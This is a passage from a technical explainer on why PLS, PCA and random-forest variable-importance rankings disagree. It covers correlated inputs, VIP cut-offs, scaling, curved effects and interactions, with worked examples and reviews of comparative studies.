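| Least squares, or PLS with two components | 0.130 | 1 | 0.500 | 1 |
| PLS with one component | 0.144 | 1.11 | 0.120 | 0.24 |
| PCA regression with two components | 0.130 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ridge regression with a constant of 1 | 0.107 | 0.82 | 0.250 | 0.50 |

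All three methods shrink B more than the thermometers, because the thermometers' shared movement has a variance of 4.6, while B has a variance of 1. Even so, ridge regression ranks B first unless the ridge constant exceeds 17, whereas one-component PLS ranks the thermometers first.

The 1.11 in the PLS row is above 1 because PLS can make the coefficients larger in a particular direction than least squares would. It still makes them smaller overall, as measured by the sum of their squares, which here falls from 0.335 to 0.118. Frank and Friedman had noticed such cases, as Druilhet and Mom (2006) recount. The increase occurs here because one-component PLS fits a single slope, and a slope large enough to make some use of B is too large for the thermometers.

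In their earlier paper, Druilhet and Mom show that PLS is least squares with constraints on directions where the least-squares estimate is small relative to its uncertainty. Their main criticism of PCA regression is that it takes only the uncertainty into account. In the example, the one-component constraint forces B's coefficient to be exactly five sixths of a thermometer's, which is the ratio of their correlations with Y. Adding the second component removes the constraint, and B's coefficient rises to almost four times a thermometer's.

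Readers need the number of components to interpret PLS coefficients, because a small coefficient for B may mean either that B has a small effect or that the model has too few components to capture it.

### Several rankings from one fitted model

Besides weights, coefficients and VIP scores, a PLS model has loadings. A loading is the slope from regressing an input on a component's score, and the algorithm uses it in step 5 to decide what to subtract. The weight determines how much the input contributes to the component's score, while the loading describes how closely the input follows that score. In PCA the same numbers serve as both weights and loadings, but in PLS the two can differ greatly.

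The selectivity ratio starts from the model's predictions. Kvalheim (2020), in *Variable importance*, describes the first step as projecting the inputs onto the model's normalised regression vector. This combines all the components into a single weighted sum, proportional to the prediction. For each input, the ratio is

selectivity ratio = (variance that the weighted sum explains) / (variance that it leaves unexplained)

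If r is the correlation between an input and the prediction, the input's selectivity ratio is r²/(1 − r²). According to the documentation for nirs4all's *variable_select_sr*, the ratio differs from VIP in practice because it uses one direction however many components the model has.

In the 12-input example, the scores are:

| Score | Each thermometer, one component | B, one component | Each thermometer, two components | B, two components |
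| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weight in the last component | 0.42 | 0.35 | −0.16 | 0.94 |
| Loading in the last component | 0.46 | 0.08 | −0.16 | 0.94 |
| Regression coefficient | 0.144 | 0.120 | 0.130 | 0.500 |
| VIP score | 1.45 | 1.21 | 1.30 | 1.89 |
| Selectivity ratio | 8.35 | 0.03 | 1.28 | 0.64 |

With one component, all five importance measures rank the thermometers first, but by very different margins. Each thermometer's weight is 1.2 times B's, while its selectivity ratio is almost 280 times B's. The component's score consists mostly of temperature, so it explains 89% of each thermometer's variance and only 3% of B's.

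With two components, the selectivity ratio still ranks the thermometers first, while the coefficients and VIP scores rank B first. In general, once PLS reaches the least-squares solution, an input's covariance with the prediction equals its covariance with Y. The selectivity ratio then ranks standardised inputs exactly by the strength of their correlation with Y, as the first weights do. Adding thermometers barely changes each thermometer's ratio, so dilution hardly affects this score.

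A drawback of the selectivity ratio is that it can be high for inputs that have no effect of their own. In the simulation design of Strobl and colleagues, X4 has no effect of its own but is more strongly correlated with Y than X5, which has a large effect. In a PLS model that has reached the least-squares solution, the selectivity ratio would be about 1.6 for X4 and 0.15 for X5, while the regression coefficients would correctly show that, of these two inputs, only X5 has an effect. This contradicts the nirs4all documentation, which claims that the ratio separates predictive inputs from nuisance inputs that are merely correlated with them.

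Whether this is a fault depends on the task. Chemists often want to know which wavelengths of a spectrum reflect the substance they are measuring, and a wavelength can do so even if it duplicates its neighbours. *Variable importance in latent variable regression models* (2014) shows by example that choosing inputs by prediction error alone can discard the most selective ones. In the reactor, B and a single thermometer would explain 61% of the variance of Y, compared with 64% for all the inputs. Selecting inputs by prediction error might therefore drop four thermometers that are as closely related to yield as the one it keeps.

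Each score also has its own selection rule. *A Partial Least Squares based algorithm for parsimonious variable selection* tried three. The first drops an input if its weight is below a chosen fraction of the largest weight in the component, the second tests whether the input's coefficient differs from zero, and the third uses VIP. With a fraction of one half, the first rule would keep all five thermometers and B in the example's first component, but only B in the second.

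### Tests of VIP as a selection method

Chong and Jun designed the best-known simulation of VIP with correlated inputs, in *Performance of some variable selection methods when multicollinearity is present* (2005). They had manufacturing in mind, where engineers want to find the "vital few" process variables that affect a product's quality. Each dataset had 500 rows and a linear outcome with exactly ten relevant inputs. They varied four things:

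- the proportion of relevant inputs among all inputs;
- the strength of the correlations between inputs;
- the pattern of the true coefficients;
- the ratio of signal to noise.

They simulated each of the resulting 108 settings 100 times. They compared selection by VIP with PLS coefficients, stepwise regression (which adds and removes inputs one at a time using significance tests) and the lasso. The lasso is a regression that penalises the sum of the absolute coefficients and so sets many of them to zero. They used five-fold cross-validation to choose the number of PLS components, the lasso's penalty and the significance levels for stepwise regression.

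Chong and Jun scored each method by how well it separated inputs with non-zero coefficients from the rest. This criterion favors VIP when several relevant inputs are near-copies. All five thermometers in the 12-input example have non-zero coefficients, so a perfect selection must include all five, as VIP does with either one or two components. The lasso is designed to select few inputs, and would lose points for leaving out a thermometer that the prediction hardly needs. When the correlated inputs have zero coefficients, like X4, the criterion penalizes VIP because the first component still gives them large weights.

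They also looked for the best cut-off, and the VIP formula shows why one value cannot suit all 108 settings. Suppose the ten relevant inputs have equal weights and the others have none. Each relevant input then scores √(p/10), which is 1.41 if there are 20 inputs and 3.16 if there are 100. A cut-off of 1 is fairly close to the relevant inputs' scores when there are 20 inputs, but when there are 100, a higher cut-off would still keep the relevant ones and exclude many others that score above 1 only by chance.

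Farrés, Platikanov and colleagues (2015), in *Comparison of the variable importance in projection (VIP) and of the selectivity*, compared VIP with the selectivity ratio on three real problems:

| Problem | Better for prediction | Better for interpretation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensory qualities of water, from its physical and chemical properties | Selectivity ratio | No clear winner reported |
| Past sea temperature, from raw chromatograms of sediment | No clear winner reported | VIP |
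| Past sea temperature, from selected chromatogram peaks | Selectivity ratio | VIP |
| Number of offspring of water fleas, from gene activity | Selectivity ratio | No clear winner reported |

They concluded that the selectivity ratio was more accurate for prediction, while VIP was more reliable for interpreting the underlying process, especially in large raw chromatograms, which record the compounds in a sample as a series of peaks.

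The evidence for that conclusion is limited. Nobody knew which inputs were truly relevant in these datasets, so Farrés and colleagues judged the selections by correlation coefficients, significance levels and their own understanding of the chemistry and biology. Using correlation coefficients somewhat favours the selectivity ratio, because in a fully fitted linear model this ratio ranks inputs by their correlation with Y. Three datasets are also few for a general rule about which score suits which purpose. Still, both scores have a good reputation among PLS users. *Variable selection in multi block regression* tested several PLS selection methods in a preliminary simulation and chose these two for its main comparison.

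### The cut-off of 1

*The Dry Secretion Metabolome*, a study of udder infections in cows, gives the usual argument for the VIP cut-off of 1, which is that every input would score 1 if all contributed equally. This is correct, but it means that whether an input passes depends on all the others in the table, including the useless ones.

Removing the six gauges from the 12-input example shows how much this matters. The weights, coefficients and predictions stay the same, but p falls from 12 to 6, so every VIP score falls by 29%:

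| Model | Each thermometer, with gauges | B, with gauges | Each thermometer, without gauges | B, without gauges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One component | 1.45 | 1.21 | 1.03 | 0.86 |
| Two components | 1.30 | 1.89 | 0.92 | 1.34 |

With the gauges in the table, the rule keeps the thermometers and B in both the one-component and two-component models. Without the gauges, it rejects B in the one-component model and all five thermometers in the two-component model. An analyst who applied the rule, refitted a two-component model to the remaining inputs and applied the rule again would end up with B alone, which explains 25% of the variance of Y instead of 64%.

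The software manual by Mehmood, Liland and Sæbø describes a safer iterative procedure, which removes some of the least informative inputs, refits the model and measures its performance at each step, then returns the set of inputs with the lowest prediction error. Measuring performance after each removal would reveal the loss of the thermometers.

The number of inputs with a VIP score above 1 is not evidence of a good model either. Suppose that Y is unrelated to any of the inputs, which are numerous and independent. The first weights are then noise with a bell-shaped distribution, and about 32% of the inputs have a VIP score above 1 in a one-component model. In *Maternal Vitamin D Deficiency During Pregnancy Alters Hepatic Metabolism*, 45 of 113 compounds (40%) scored at least 1. Those scores may well reflect real differences, but the study's cross-validated error rates of about 4% are much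 better evidence that the model found something.

VIP scores are scaled so that their squares average 1, which means their mean cannot exceed 1 in any PLS model. *Seminal Plasma Metabolomic Responses to Selenium Supplementation and Testicular Heat Stress*, a study of rams, shows how easily this effect of the scaling can be mistaken for a finding. It reports scores of at least 1 for 239 of 536 compounds, with a mean of 0.927 and a standard deviation of 0.376. It interprets the mean being slightly below 1 as a sign that many compounds contributed moderately while a subset discriminated more strongly. The mean of the squared scores, calculated as 0.927² + 0.376², is 1.00.

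Researchers and software use different VIP cutoffs. *Variable Importance Plot* (2026), from the manual for the statistics program JMP, uses 0.8 and suggests deleting an input below that only if its coefficient is also small. *Integrated Metabolomics and Microbial Profiling in Patients with Irritable Bowel Syndrome* required a score above 1.2. In the example with one component and no gauges, B would pass at 0.8 but fail at 1 or 1.2.

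Another option is to choose the cut-off by cross-validation. A 2026 study of beer, *Key Indicator Detection and Authenticity Identification of Beer Based on Near-Infrared Spectroscopy*, tried cut-offs from 0.1 to 1.2 in steps of 0.1 and kept the one with the lowest ten-fold cross-validation error. This tunes the cut-off for prediction, but it does not make the selected wavelengths more meaningful individually, because several very different selections can predict almost equally well when neighbouring wavelengths are correlated.

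Another option is to replace the cut-off with a significance test. *Capturing functional connectomics using Riemannian partial least squares* (2023) objects that the cut-off is based on the mathematical rather than statistical properties of VIP. It instead compares each input's real score with its scores in models refitted to permuted data. The P-value is the share of permuted models in which the input scores higher than it does on the real data.

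A cutoff from permuted models is better than a fixed one, but it can miss obvious effects in a small table with strong correlations. The squared scores average 1 in the permuted models too, so a correlated block can score highly there by chance. If the five thermometers have equal weights in a one-component model with 12 inputs, each can score at most 1.55, when the other seven inputs have no weight. Their real score is 1.45. Permuted models can exceed that whenever the thermometers have most of the chance correlation with Y, even though the real correlation of 0.6 is far stronger than anything chance would produce in a few hundred rows. A test of each input's covariance with Y would not have this problem, because covariances do not have to add up to a fixed total.

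Many studies combine VIP with other filters. *Combined transcriptome and metabolome analysis reveals nitrogen-responsive genes and metabolites*, a 2026 study of sugar beet seedlings, required a VIP score above 1, a minimum change in concentration and a P-value below 0.05. Unusually, the paper states that these are not three independent safeguards, since all of them come from the same data, with three samples per group. The first PLS weight depends on the same difference between groups that the other two filters measure, so a compound that differs between the groups by chance tends to pass all three.

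## Disagreements caused by scale, curved effects and interactions

Correlation between inputs explains many conflicting rankings, but random forests, PCA and PLS can also rank unrelated inputs differently. Sometimes they disagree only because of the units of measurement. In other cases, the outcome depends on the inputs in a way that straight lines or single splits describe poorly.

### Units and scale

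A tree split depends only on the order of an input's values. If a change of unit triples every acidity reading (B), the best cut-off also triples, and the same rows end up on each side. *Ranking Perspective for Tree-based Methods with Applications to Symbolic Feature Selection* (2024) notes that the same holds when each input is multiplied by its own non-zero constant.

PCA and PLS respond to variance, so the unit matters to both. The table shows what happens in the 12-input example if B has a different multiplier and the other inputs stay standardised:

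| Multiplier for B | Inputs in the first PCA component | One-component VIP, each A input | One-component VIP, B | Variance reduction from a root split on B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/3 | N1 to N6 | 1.54 | 0.43 | 0.159 |
| 1 | N1 to N6 | 1.45 | 1.21 | 0.159 |
| 3 | B | 1.03 | 2.58 | 0.159 |

Tripling B raises its variance to 9, more than the 5.5 of the gauges' component, so B alone becomes the first PCA component. It also triples B's covariance with Y, so PLS ranks B above the thermometers. If B were instead multiplied by 1/3, it would fall below the usual VIP cut-off of 1.

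With a second PLS component, the model matches least squares, so its predictions no longer depend on the units. The VIP scores still depend on the units. Tripling B's values raises its two-component VIP from 1.89 to 2.56, although the predicted yields stay the same.

This is why metabolomics protocols such as *Notame* (Klåvus, Kokla and colleagues, 2020) require standardising before PCA and PLS but not before a random forest. *The Impact of Feature Scaling In Machine Learning* (Pinheiro, de Oliveira and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 scaling methods on 16 datasets and found that forests performed about equally well with any of them. *A comparison of random forest and its Gini importance* (Menze, Kelm and colleagues, 2009) found that enlarging an irrelevant input hardly affected a forest but eventually made PLS less accurate.

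Standardising solves the problem of units, but it is only one of several reasonable treatments, and PCA rankings can depend heavily on the choice. van den Berg, Hoefsloot and colleagues (2006), in *Centering, scaling, and transformations*, measured 140 compounds in bacteria grown on four different carbon sources. They ranked the compounds by their variance-weighted squared loadings on the first three components. One compound, glyceraldehyde-3-phosphate, ended up in very different places:

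| Treatment after subtracting the mean | Rank out of 140 |
| --- | --- |
| None | 71st |
| Divide by the mean | 38th |
| Divide by the standard deviation | 11th |
| Divide by the range | 1st |

A forest would make the same splits after all four treatments. Van den Berg and colleagues preferred the last two because the rankings no longer favoured abundant compounds. But dividing by the range gave the least stable ranking when they left out some experiments, since a range depends on just two values. They also warned against trying one treatment after another until the results match expectations.

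Forests are slightly more sensitive to curved transformations, such as taking logarithms. The order of the values stays the same, so the tree divides its training rows as before and MDI does not change. But the cut-off can move. The midpoint between neighbouring values of 1 and 100 is 50.5 on the original scale and 10 on a logarithmic one, so a new row with a value of 20 would fall below the first cut-off but above the second. Galili and Meilijson (2016), in *Splitting matters*, found that the choice of cut-off could lead to a misclassification error of 9% when 10 observations determined the split, but 1% with 100 observations. Permutation importance can change a little because it uses rows that were not used to train the tree.

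### Curved effects

Suppose an input X is spread evenly between −1 and 1, and Y = X². X determines Y completely, but their covariance is zero because Y rises as X moves away from zero in either direction. PLS therefore gives X a weight and a VIP score of zero.

A tree can use X, but a cut at the centre doesn't help because both halves have the same average Y. The best first cut, at 0.71 or −0.71, separates one end, where Y is high, from the rest and removes 31% of the variance. If the first cut is at 0.71, a second near −0.65 separates the other end, and together they remove 76%. Scornet's result on additive effects covers curves like this one too, so MDI can give X full credit for its effect on Y.

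In the reactor, yield might be highest at medium acidity and fall on both sides. B could then have no correlation with yield, and PLS would rank it alongside the six irrelevant gauges, while a forest could still rank it highly. The range of the data matters as much as the shape of the effect. If X runs from 0 to 1 instead of from −1 to 1, its correlation with X² is 0.97, and PLS can easily detect the effect. An engineer who had only run the reactor on one side of the best acidity would see little disagreement between the methods.

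The simplest remedy is to add a squared column for each input. In the symmetric example, PLS then gives the X² column all the weight. The analyst has to credit that weight to X, which now has two scores. Subtracting the mean before squaring is also important, because otherwise an input whose values are all positive can be almost perfectly correlated with its square, and the two columns dilute each other's scores. Squared columns that add nothing to the predictions also raise the VIP scores of the other inputs, as the gauges do.

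*Penalized Partial Least Squares Based on B-Splines Transformations* replaces each input with several columns that cover different parts of its range, so PLS can fit many shapes besides a parabola.

Kernel PLS handles curves without listing the shapes in advance. Duma, Sihvonen and colleagues (2023), in *KF-PLS*, describe how it replaces the table of inputs with a table of similarities between rows. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel:

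similarity = exp(−d² / 2σ²)

Here d is the distance between two rows and σ controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. Ordinary PLS then runs on the similarities. In a test with four classes arranged in concentric circles, plain PLS classified 70% of cases correctly, and kernel PLS with a tuned kernel classified all of them correctly. In predicting the strength of concrete, kernel PLS raised a measure of predictive fit, which has a maximum of 1, from 0.90 to 0.96.

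Kernel PLS gains accuracy, but the inputs no longer have weights or VIP scores of their own, because its coefficients belong to training rows, as the weights of a forest do in O'Connell's description. An analyst can still rank the inputs by permutation importance. Kernel PLS also remains sensitive to units, because tripling an input's values multiplies its contribution to the squared distances by nine.

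### Interactions

Two inputs interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. An extreme case is the exclusive-or relation, as in a stair light controlled by two switches. The light (Y) is on when the upstairs switch (X1) and the downstairs switch (X2) are in different positions. Knowing the position of only one switch doesn't help predict whether the light is on, but the two positions together determine it.

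Now add a cheap light sensor, X3. It copies Y in 80% of rows and gives a random reading in the others, so it is right 90% of the time. If each switch is independently up or down half the time, the scores are:

| Score | X1 | X2 | X3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VIP score in PLS | 0 | 0 | 1.73 |
| MDI with mtry 1, in bits | 0.323 | 0.323 | 0.354 |
| MDI with mtry 3, in bits | 0.234 | 0.234 | 0.531 |
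| Permutation importance in the best predictor (rise in error rate) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

PLS puts all its weight on the sensor because neither switch covaries with Y. The best predictor ignores the sensor and uses only the two switches, which together predict Y without error. PCA cannot rank the three inputs because they are uncorrelated and every direction has the same variance.

The MDI values are exact for fully grown trees with unlimited data. With mtry at 3, every tree splits first on the sensor, which removes 0.531 of the 1 bit of uncertainty. Neither switch alone reduces the rest, so the tree splits on one at random, and a split on the other then removes the remaining 0.469. With mtry at 1, some trees split on both switches before the sensor, which leaves no uncertainty for the sensor to remove.

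A less reliable sensor makes the disagreement worse. If it copies Y in only 20% of rows, its MDI with mtry at 1 falls to 0.019, while each switch's MDI rises to 0.490. The sensor's VIP score is still 1.73, although the PLS model now explains 4% of the variance of Y.

Few real interactions are this hard to detect. For example, if Y is the product of two independent inputs that run from 0 to 1, Y tends to rise with each input, and a linear model explains 86% of the variance. PLS misses only the part of an interaction that the inputs' separate effects don't explain.

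Forests can miss this remaining part too, despite their reputation for finding interactions. The algorithm greedily picks the split that helps most immediately, without considering later splits. *Breiman meets Bellman* (2023) shows that the first greedy split on exclusive-or data is effectively random. This does no harm in a table that contains only the two switches, because the next split can use the other switch. But suppose the table also has 98 irrelevant yes/no inputs and no sensor. A balanced tree grown on 1,000 rows has about ten levels. If it chooses inputs at random, about 81% of its branches will use neither switch.

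Tan, Klusowski and Balasubramanian (2024), in *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators*, studied independent yes/no inputs, only a few of which affect Y. They proved that for exclusive-or and similar relations, the number of rows a greedy tree needs grows exponentially with the number of inputs. The same lower bound applies to forests. A search over all possible trees would need a number of rows that grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs, so the difficulty comes from the greedy search rather than the form of the model.

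Greedy trees do much better when the interacting inputs also have effects that help the tree find them. Tan and colleagues give the example x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, with inputs coded as −1 and 1. The tree can find x₁ and x₂ through their separate effects, and once it has split on both, x₃ becomes useful. Roughly, this works when the terms can be ordered so that each one introduces at most one new input.

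The problem also occurs with numerical inputs and ordinary amounts of data. Blum, Hiabu and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Variables unseen by Random Forests*, simulated 500 rows of

Y = 10(X1 − 0.5)(X2 − 0.5) + X3 + X4 + X5 + X6 + noise

with independent inputs between 0 and 1. The interaction accounts for about two thirds of the variance that the inputs can explain. A tuned random forest had an average squared error of 0.518. Interaction forests, which can cut on two inputs at once, reduced this to 0.151. More data did not rescue the ordinary forest, whose error with a million rows was still higher than that of the alternatives with 5,000. A low mtry forces some splits on X1 and X2, but in this simulation the forest did best when every input was available at every split.

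Blum and colleagues did not report importance scores, but those of the best possible predictor can be calculated from the formula. Shuffling X1 would raise its average squared error by 1.39, compared with 0.17 for X3. PLS would give X1 and X2 no weight, and a forest that seldom splits on them would also undervalue them, so the two methods might well agree and both be wrong. *Models under which random forests perform badly; consequences for applications* (2019) makes the more general point that if Y is independent of each of two inputs taken separately, a forest typically fails to make full use of both, even when together they are the strongest predictor available.

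Adding a column for the product of two inputs can help both random forests and PLS. If the switches are coded as −1 and 1, their product determines the light exactly, so a tree can split on it directly and PLS can give it a weight. *Large Scale Prediction with Decision Trees* (2021) suggests adding the product of every pair, which takes 66 extra columns for 12 inputs and 499,500 for 1,000. The data do not determine how to divide a product column's importance between its two inputs.

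### Diagonal boundaries

Trees also struggle with some relations that are easy for PLS. Suppose X1 and X2 are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and a row belongs to class 1 if X1 is greater than X2. PLS gives the two inputs equal and opposite weights, so its first component is proportional to X1 − X2. One cut-off on that component separates the classes perfectly.

*Statistical Advantages of Oblique Randomized Decision Trees and Forests* (2024) explains that a standard tree splits on one input at a time, so it divides the data into boxes and can only approximate a diagonal boundary with steps. For example, a tree that cuts X1 into 25 equal strips and then cuts each strip once on X2 uses 49 splits and still misclassifies 1% of rows.

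Each of these splits gets only a small part of the credit, which can give a simpler input an advantage. Suppose a yes/no input Z agrees with the class in 77% of rows and is otherwise unrelated to X1 and X2. Its correlation with the class is 0.54, slightly below the 0.58 of X1 and X2 (ignoring the sign), so one-component PLS ranks it last. But splitting on Z lowers the Gini index by 0.146, while the best first split on X1 or X2 lowers it by only 0.125. A tree with all three inputs available at the first split therefore splits on Z. Later splits on X1 and X2 increase their share of the credit, so the final ranking depends on how deep the trees grow.

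Sums of many inputs cause a similar problem. If Y is the sum of 16 independent, normally distributed inputs with equal variances, one PLS component explains all of its variance. A tree with four levels of splits explains about 16%, and a tree with ten levels and 1,024 final groups explains about 40%. A forest does better than a single tree because its trees use different inputs, but it still needs far more data than PLS to recover a simple sum.

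Trees have even more trouble capturing the difference between two inputs when the inputs are correlated. In Jolliffe's airport example, the useful signal was the gap between temperature and dew point. If two such inputs have a correlation of 0.95 and Y is their difference, each explains only 2.5% of Y's variance on its own, and the best first split removes 1.6%. One PLS component again explains all of Y's variance. Adding the difference as a column solves this in practice, because a tree can then use it in a single split.

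Oblique forests split on weighted sums of inputs, so the analyst doesn't need to know the right combination beforehand. According to *Sparse Projection Oblique Randomer Forests* (2015), Breiman proposed a version with random weights between −1 and 1. *Jacobian Aligned Random Forests* (2025) describes Rotation Forest, which applies PCA to random groups of inputs and then grows ordinary trees on the components. *Oblique Bayesian additive regression trees* (2024) reports that random combinations lowered prediction error by 3% to 8.5% compared with standard forests, and that randomly rotating the data helped in about two thirds of experiments.

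Oblique splits make importance harder to assign because each split uses several inputs. They also bring back the dependence on units. Tripling B triples its influence on any weighted sum with fixed weights, so an analyst using an oblique forest has to consider scaling much as one using PLS does.

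## Studies that ran both kinds of method on the same data

In 2009, Menze and colleagues tested whether a random forest could choose the inputs for a PLS model. They used 11 classification tasks based on infrared or magnetic resonance spectra. Each input, called a channel, is the strength of the signal at one wavelength or frequency, so neighbouring channels tend to be highly correlated. One task was to recognise BSE ("mad cow disease") in 200 samples of dried cattle serum, each with 3,629 channels. The others involved wines, brain tumours and yeast species.

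Their procedure ranked the channels, removed the lowest 20%, refitted the classifier, and repeated these steps until no channels were left. They compared three rankings: a forest's Gini importance (MDI), the absolute PLS coefficients, and a significance test that looks at one channel at a time. They also tuned both the forest's settings and the number of PLS components. The table gives the percentage of cases classified correctly in six of the tasks:

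| Task | PLS, all channels | PLS, channels chosen by PLS coefficient | PLS, chosen by single-channel test | PLS, chosen by Gini importance | Forest, chosen by Gini importance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BSE, original spectra | 66.8 | 68.0 | 80.7 | 84.1 | 77.4 |
| BSE, smoothed spectra | 72.7 | 85.0 | 80.4 | 86.8 | 77.3 |
| French or other wine | 69.5 | 66.9 | 83.7 | 82.4 | 81.2 |
| Red or white grape | 77.0 | 91.7 | 98.1 | 98.4 | 94.2 |
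| Centre of a tumour | 71.6 | 71.8 | 73.9 | 72.6 | 74.3 |
| First yeast species | 94.9 | 95.3 | 95.1 | 95.6 | 90.3 |

On the original BSE spectra, the forest's ranking improved PLS by 17 percentage points, while the ranking from PLS's own coefficients improved it by one point. Most of that gap disappeared when Menze and colleagues smoothed the spectra and merged neighbouring channels, leaving 1,209 channels. Merging averages out the noise in single channels and leaves fewer nearly identical channels for PLS to spread a coefficient across. Either effect could have narrowed the gap, and the experiment does not separate them.

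The single-channel test also did well, so most of the gain did not depend on a forest's ability to find interactions. All the gains from selection are somewhat overstated, because Menze and colleagues reported the best test accuracy reached during the elimination. A forest does not always choose better inputs. In Chen and colleagues' tool-wear data, the inputs with the highest PCA loading scores predicted better than those with the highest forest importance.

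The forest was better at ranking channels than at using them. With all channels available, it was more accurate than PLS in six of the 11 tasks. After selection by Gini importance, PLS was more accurate in ten. (Menze and colleagues write that the linear methods won on every dataset, but their figures show an exception for the tumour centre.)

### Noise in one channel and noise in all of them

Feature selection helped PLS a lot on the BSE and wine spectra, but hardly at all on the tumour and yeast spectra. To find out why, Menze and colleagues plotted each channel's variance against its correlation with the class. In the tumour and yeast spectra, the channels with the highest variance were also the most relevant. The BSE and wine spectra had many channels with high variance and little relevance, which can pull PLS components away from the useful signal. Menze and colleagues had rescaled every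 spectrum to the same total area, but this does not equalise the channels' variances.

They then tested the explanation on simulated data with two classes of 400 rows each, two relevant inputs and one irrelevant input. First, they multiplied the irrelevant input by factors of up to about a million. This left the forest's accuracy and importance scores almost unchanged and hurt PLS only at large factors. Smaller factors did little harm to PLS because, in 800 rows, an irrelevant input typically has a chance correlation of only about 0.035 with the class. By a rough calculation, its covariance with the class matches that of a relevant input once the factor reaches about 28.

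In the second experiment, they added a random offset to each row, the same for every input in that row. Real spectra have such offsets when the baseline shifts between measurements. This time the forest failed, while PLS was unaffected.

The simulated classes have centres at (0, 1) and (1, 0), and each input has a standard deviation of 0.5 within a class. The best single cut on one input classifies 84% of rows correctly, and the best cut on the difference between the two inputs classifies 92% correctly. Now add an offset with a standard deviation of 2. The cut on one input drops to 60%, but the difference still gives 92%, because the offset cancels out. PLS finds the difference directly, while a tree has to approximate it in steps. (These figures leave out a rescaling of each row that Menze and colleagues applied before fitting.)

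In the real spectra, offsets of around 1% of the largest amplitude were enough to make the forest useless as a classifier. PLS also classified less accurately, but the drop was smaller. The forest's importance scores stayed useful at larger offsets than the single-channel test did. At large enough offsets, though, all three simulated inputs had similar scores, so the ranking no longer separated relevant inputs from noise.

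These experiments are unusually informative because they changed one property of the data at a time. But they measured how well PLS predicted, not how its ranking of the inputs changed.

### How far the lists overlap

If two rankings were unrelated, their top lists would still have some inputs in common. The expected number is

length of the first list × length of the second list / number of inputs

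Several later studies provide lists from both a forest and a PLS model. Zetes, Moisoiu and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensionality reduction and metabolite panel derivation in urinary metabolomics*, looked for signs of breast cancer in the urine of two groups of women. Li, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Metabolomic Comparison of Patients With Colorectal Cancer at Different Anticancer Treatment Stages*, compared healthy people with three groups of patients. Outside cancer research, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Analysis of Polyphenols in Lonicera caerulea Based on Mid-Infrared Spectroscopy*, estimated the polyphenol content of honeysuckle berries. An older study, Lalanne, Falissard and colleagues (2012), in *Refining developmental coordination disorder subtyping with multivariate statistical methods*, used 49 pass-or-fail items to distinguish three subtypes of dyspraxia, a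 disorder of movement coordination in children. The table also includes Attolico's models of Singapore's economic growth, averaged over the whole forecasting period:

| Data | Rows | Inputs | Forest list | PLS list | Shared | Expected by chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breast cancer, cohort A | 50 | 224 | 25 | 25 | 10 | 2.8 |
| Breast cancer, cohort B | 75 | 129 | 25 | 25 | 12 | 4.8 |
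| Colorectal cancer | 106 | about 50 | 15 | 15 | 7 | 4.5 |
| Honeysuckle spectra | 152 | 7,468 | 2,240 | 2,599 | 984 | 780 |
| Singapore growth | up to 134 | about 70 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 1.4 |
| Dyspraxia | 46 | 49 | 8 | 11 | 8 | 1.8 |

In both breast cancer cohorts, two unrelated lists would share this many features by chance less than once in 4,000 tries. Still, more than half of the features on each list are missing from the other, including some near the top. In cohort B, the forest's second most important feature is missing from the VIP list. In cohort A, both methods have the same features in first and second place, but the forest's third is missing from the VIP list.

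Zetes and colleagues set mtry to the square root of the number of features without tuning it, and they do not say how many components their PLS model had. Changing either setting can reorder a ranking, so other reasonable choices might have made the overlap larger or smaller. They also ran the two methods in different software and describe normalisation only for the forest analysis, so some of the disagreement may come from scaling.

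The colorectal cancer overlap is much weaker evidence of agreement, because two unrelated lists would share seven or more features about 9% of the time. Li and colleagues took the overlap as a sign that the choice of method can considerably change which compounds look interesting. They then used only PLS, on the grounds that it is the usual method in their field. They report neither mtry nor the number of components.

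The honeysuckle lists share only 1.26 times as many wavelengths as expected by chance. Of the wavelengths with a VIP score of at least 1, 38% were in the forest's top 30%. This small excess is weaker evidence of agreement than it would be with thousands of independent inputs, because the wavelengths are far from independent. The instrument could resolve about 900 separate points across its range but recorded 7,468, so each point has at least seven near-copies. Absorption bands are wider than the instrument's resolution, so even separately resolved points can be correlated. The 984 shared wavelengths therefore represent far fewer than 984 independent matches.

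The methods largely agreed on which of Singapore's indicators matter, but ranked them differently. The random forest and VIP rankings shared eight of their top ten indicators before the COVID-19 crisis, nine during it and six afterwards. Over the whole period, the PCA-based regression shared six of its top ten with each of the other methods.

The dyspraxia study has the most complete overlap, but it also shows that such overlap can depend on the PLS analysis used. Lalanne and colleagues tuned mtry and the number of components by cross-validation. All eight items that were significant in the forest were among the 11 chosen by sparse PLS, a version that sets some weights to exactly zero. They then fitted ordinary PLS, which predicted about as well in cross-validation (92% correct, compared with 94% for sparse PLS and 92% for the forest), and tested its loadings on each of six components against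 loadings from shuffled data. This test selected 18 items, only three of which were among the forest's eight, about as many as expected by chance (2.9).

The two items that the forest ranked highest, finger movements and imitating gestures, did not pass this test on any component, but ordinary PLS gave them the largest scores for identifying each of the two most common subtypes. The test is probably the reason, because it has the same weakness as permutation tests of VIP scores, which is that the loadings have a fixed total in shuffled data too. Lalanne and colleagues found that VIP gave results close to their other PLS scores, but they did not investigate why no item was significant on the first component.

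### Whether overlap validates a feature

Zetes and colleagues interpret the shared features as "stable discriminatory signals rather than methodological artifacts". Wu and colleagues describe the intersection of the two lists as a "dual-lock" filter that removes chance correlations. The reasoning is that a forest and PLS work so differently that they are unlikely to produce the same error.

But both methods use the same rows and the same outcome. Even if none of the 224 features in cohort A were related to cancer, some would differ between the 35 patients and the 15 controls by chance, and both methods would tend to rank those features highly. The two lists would therefore tend to share more than 2.8 features. None of these studies reports a fairer baseline, which would come from shuffling the diagnoses many times, rerunning both methods each time and counting the shared features.

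The patients in cohort A were also, on average, 11 years older than the controls. A compound that changes with age could rank highly in both methods without being linked to cancer. Zetes and colleagues acknowledge that they could not adjust for age because they lacked the data for individual women.

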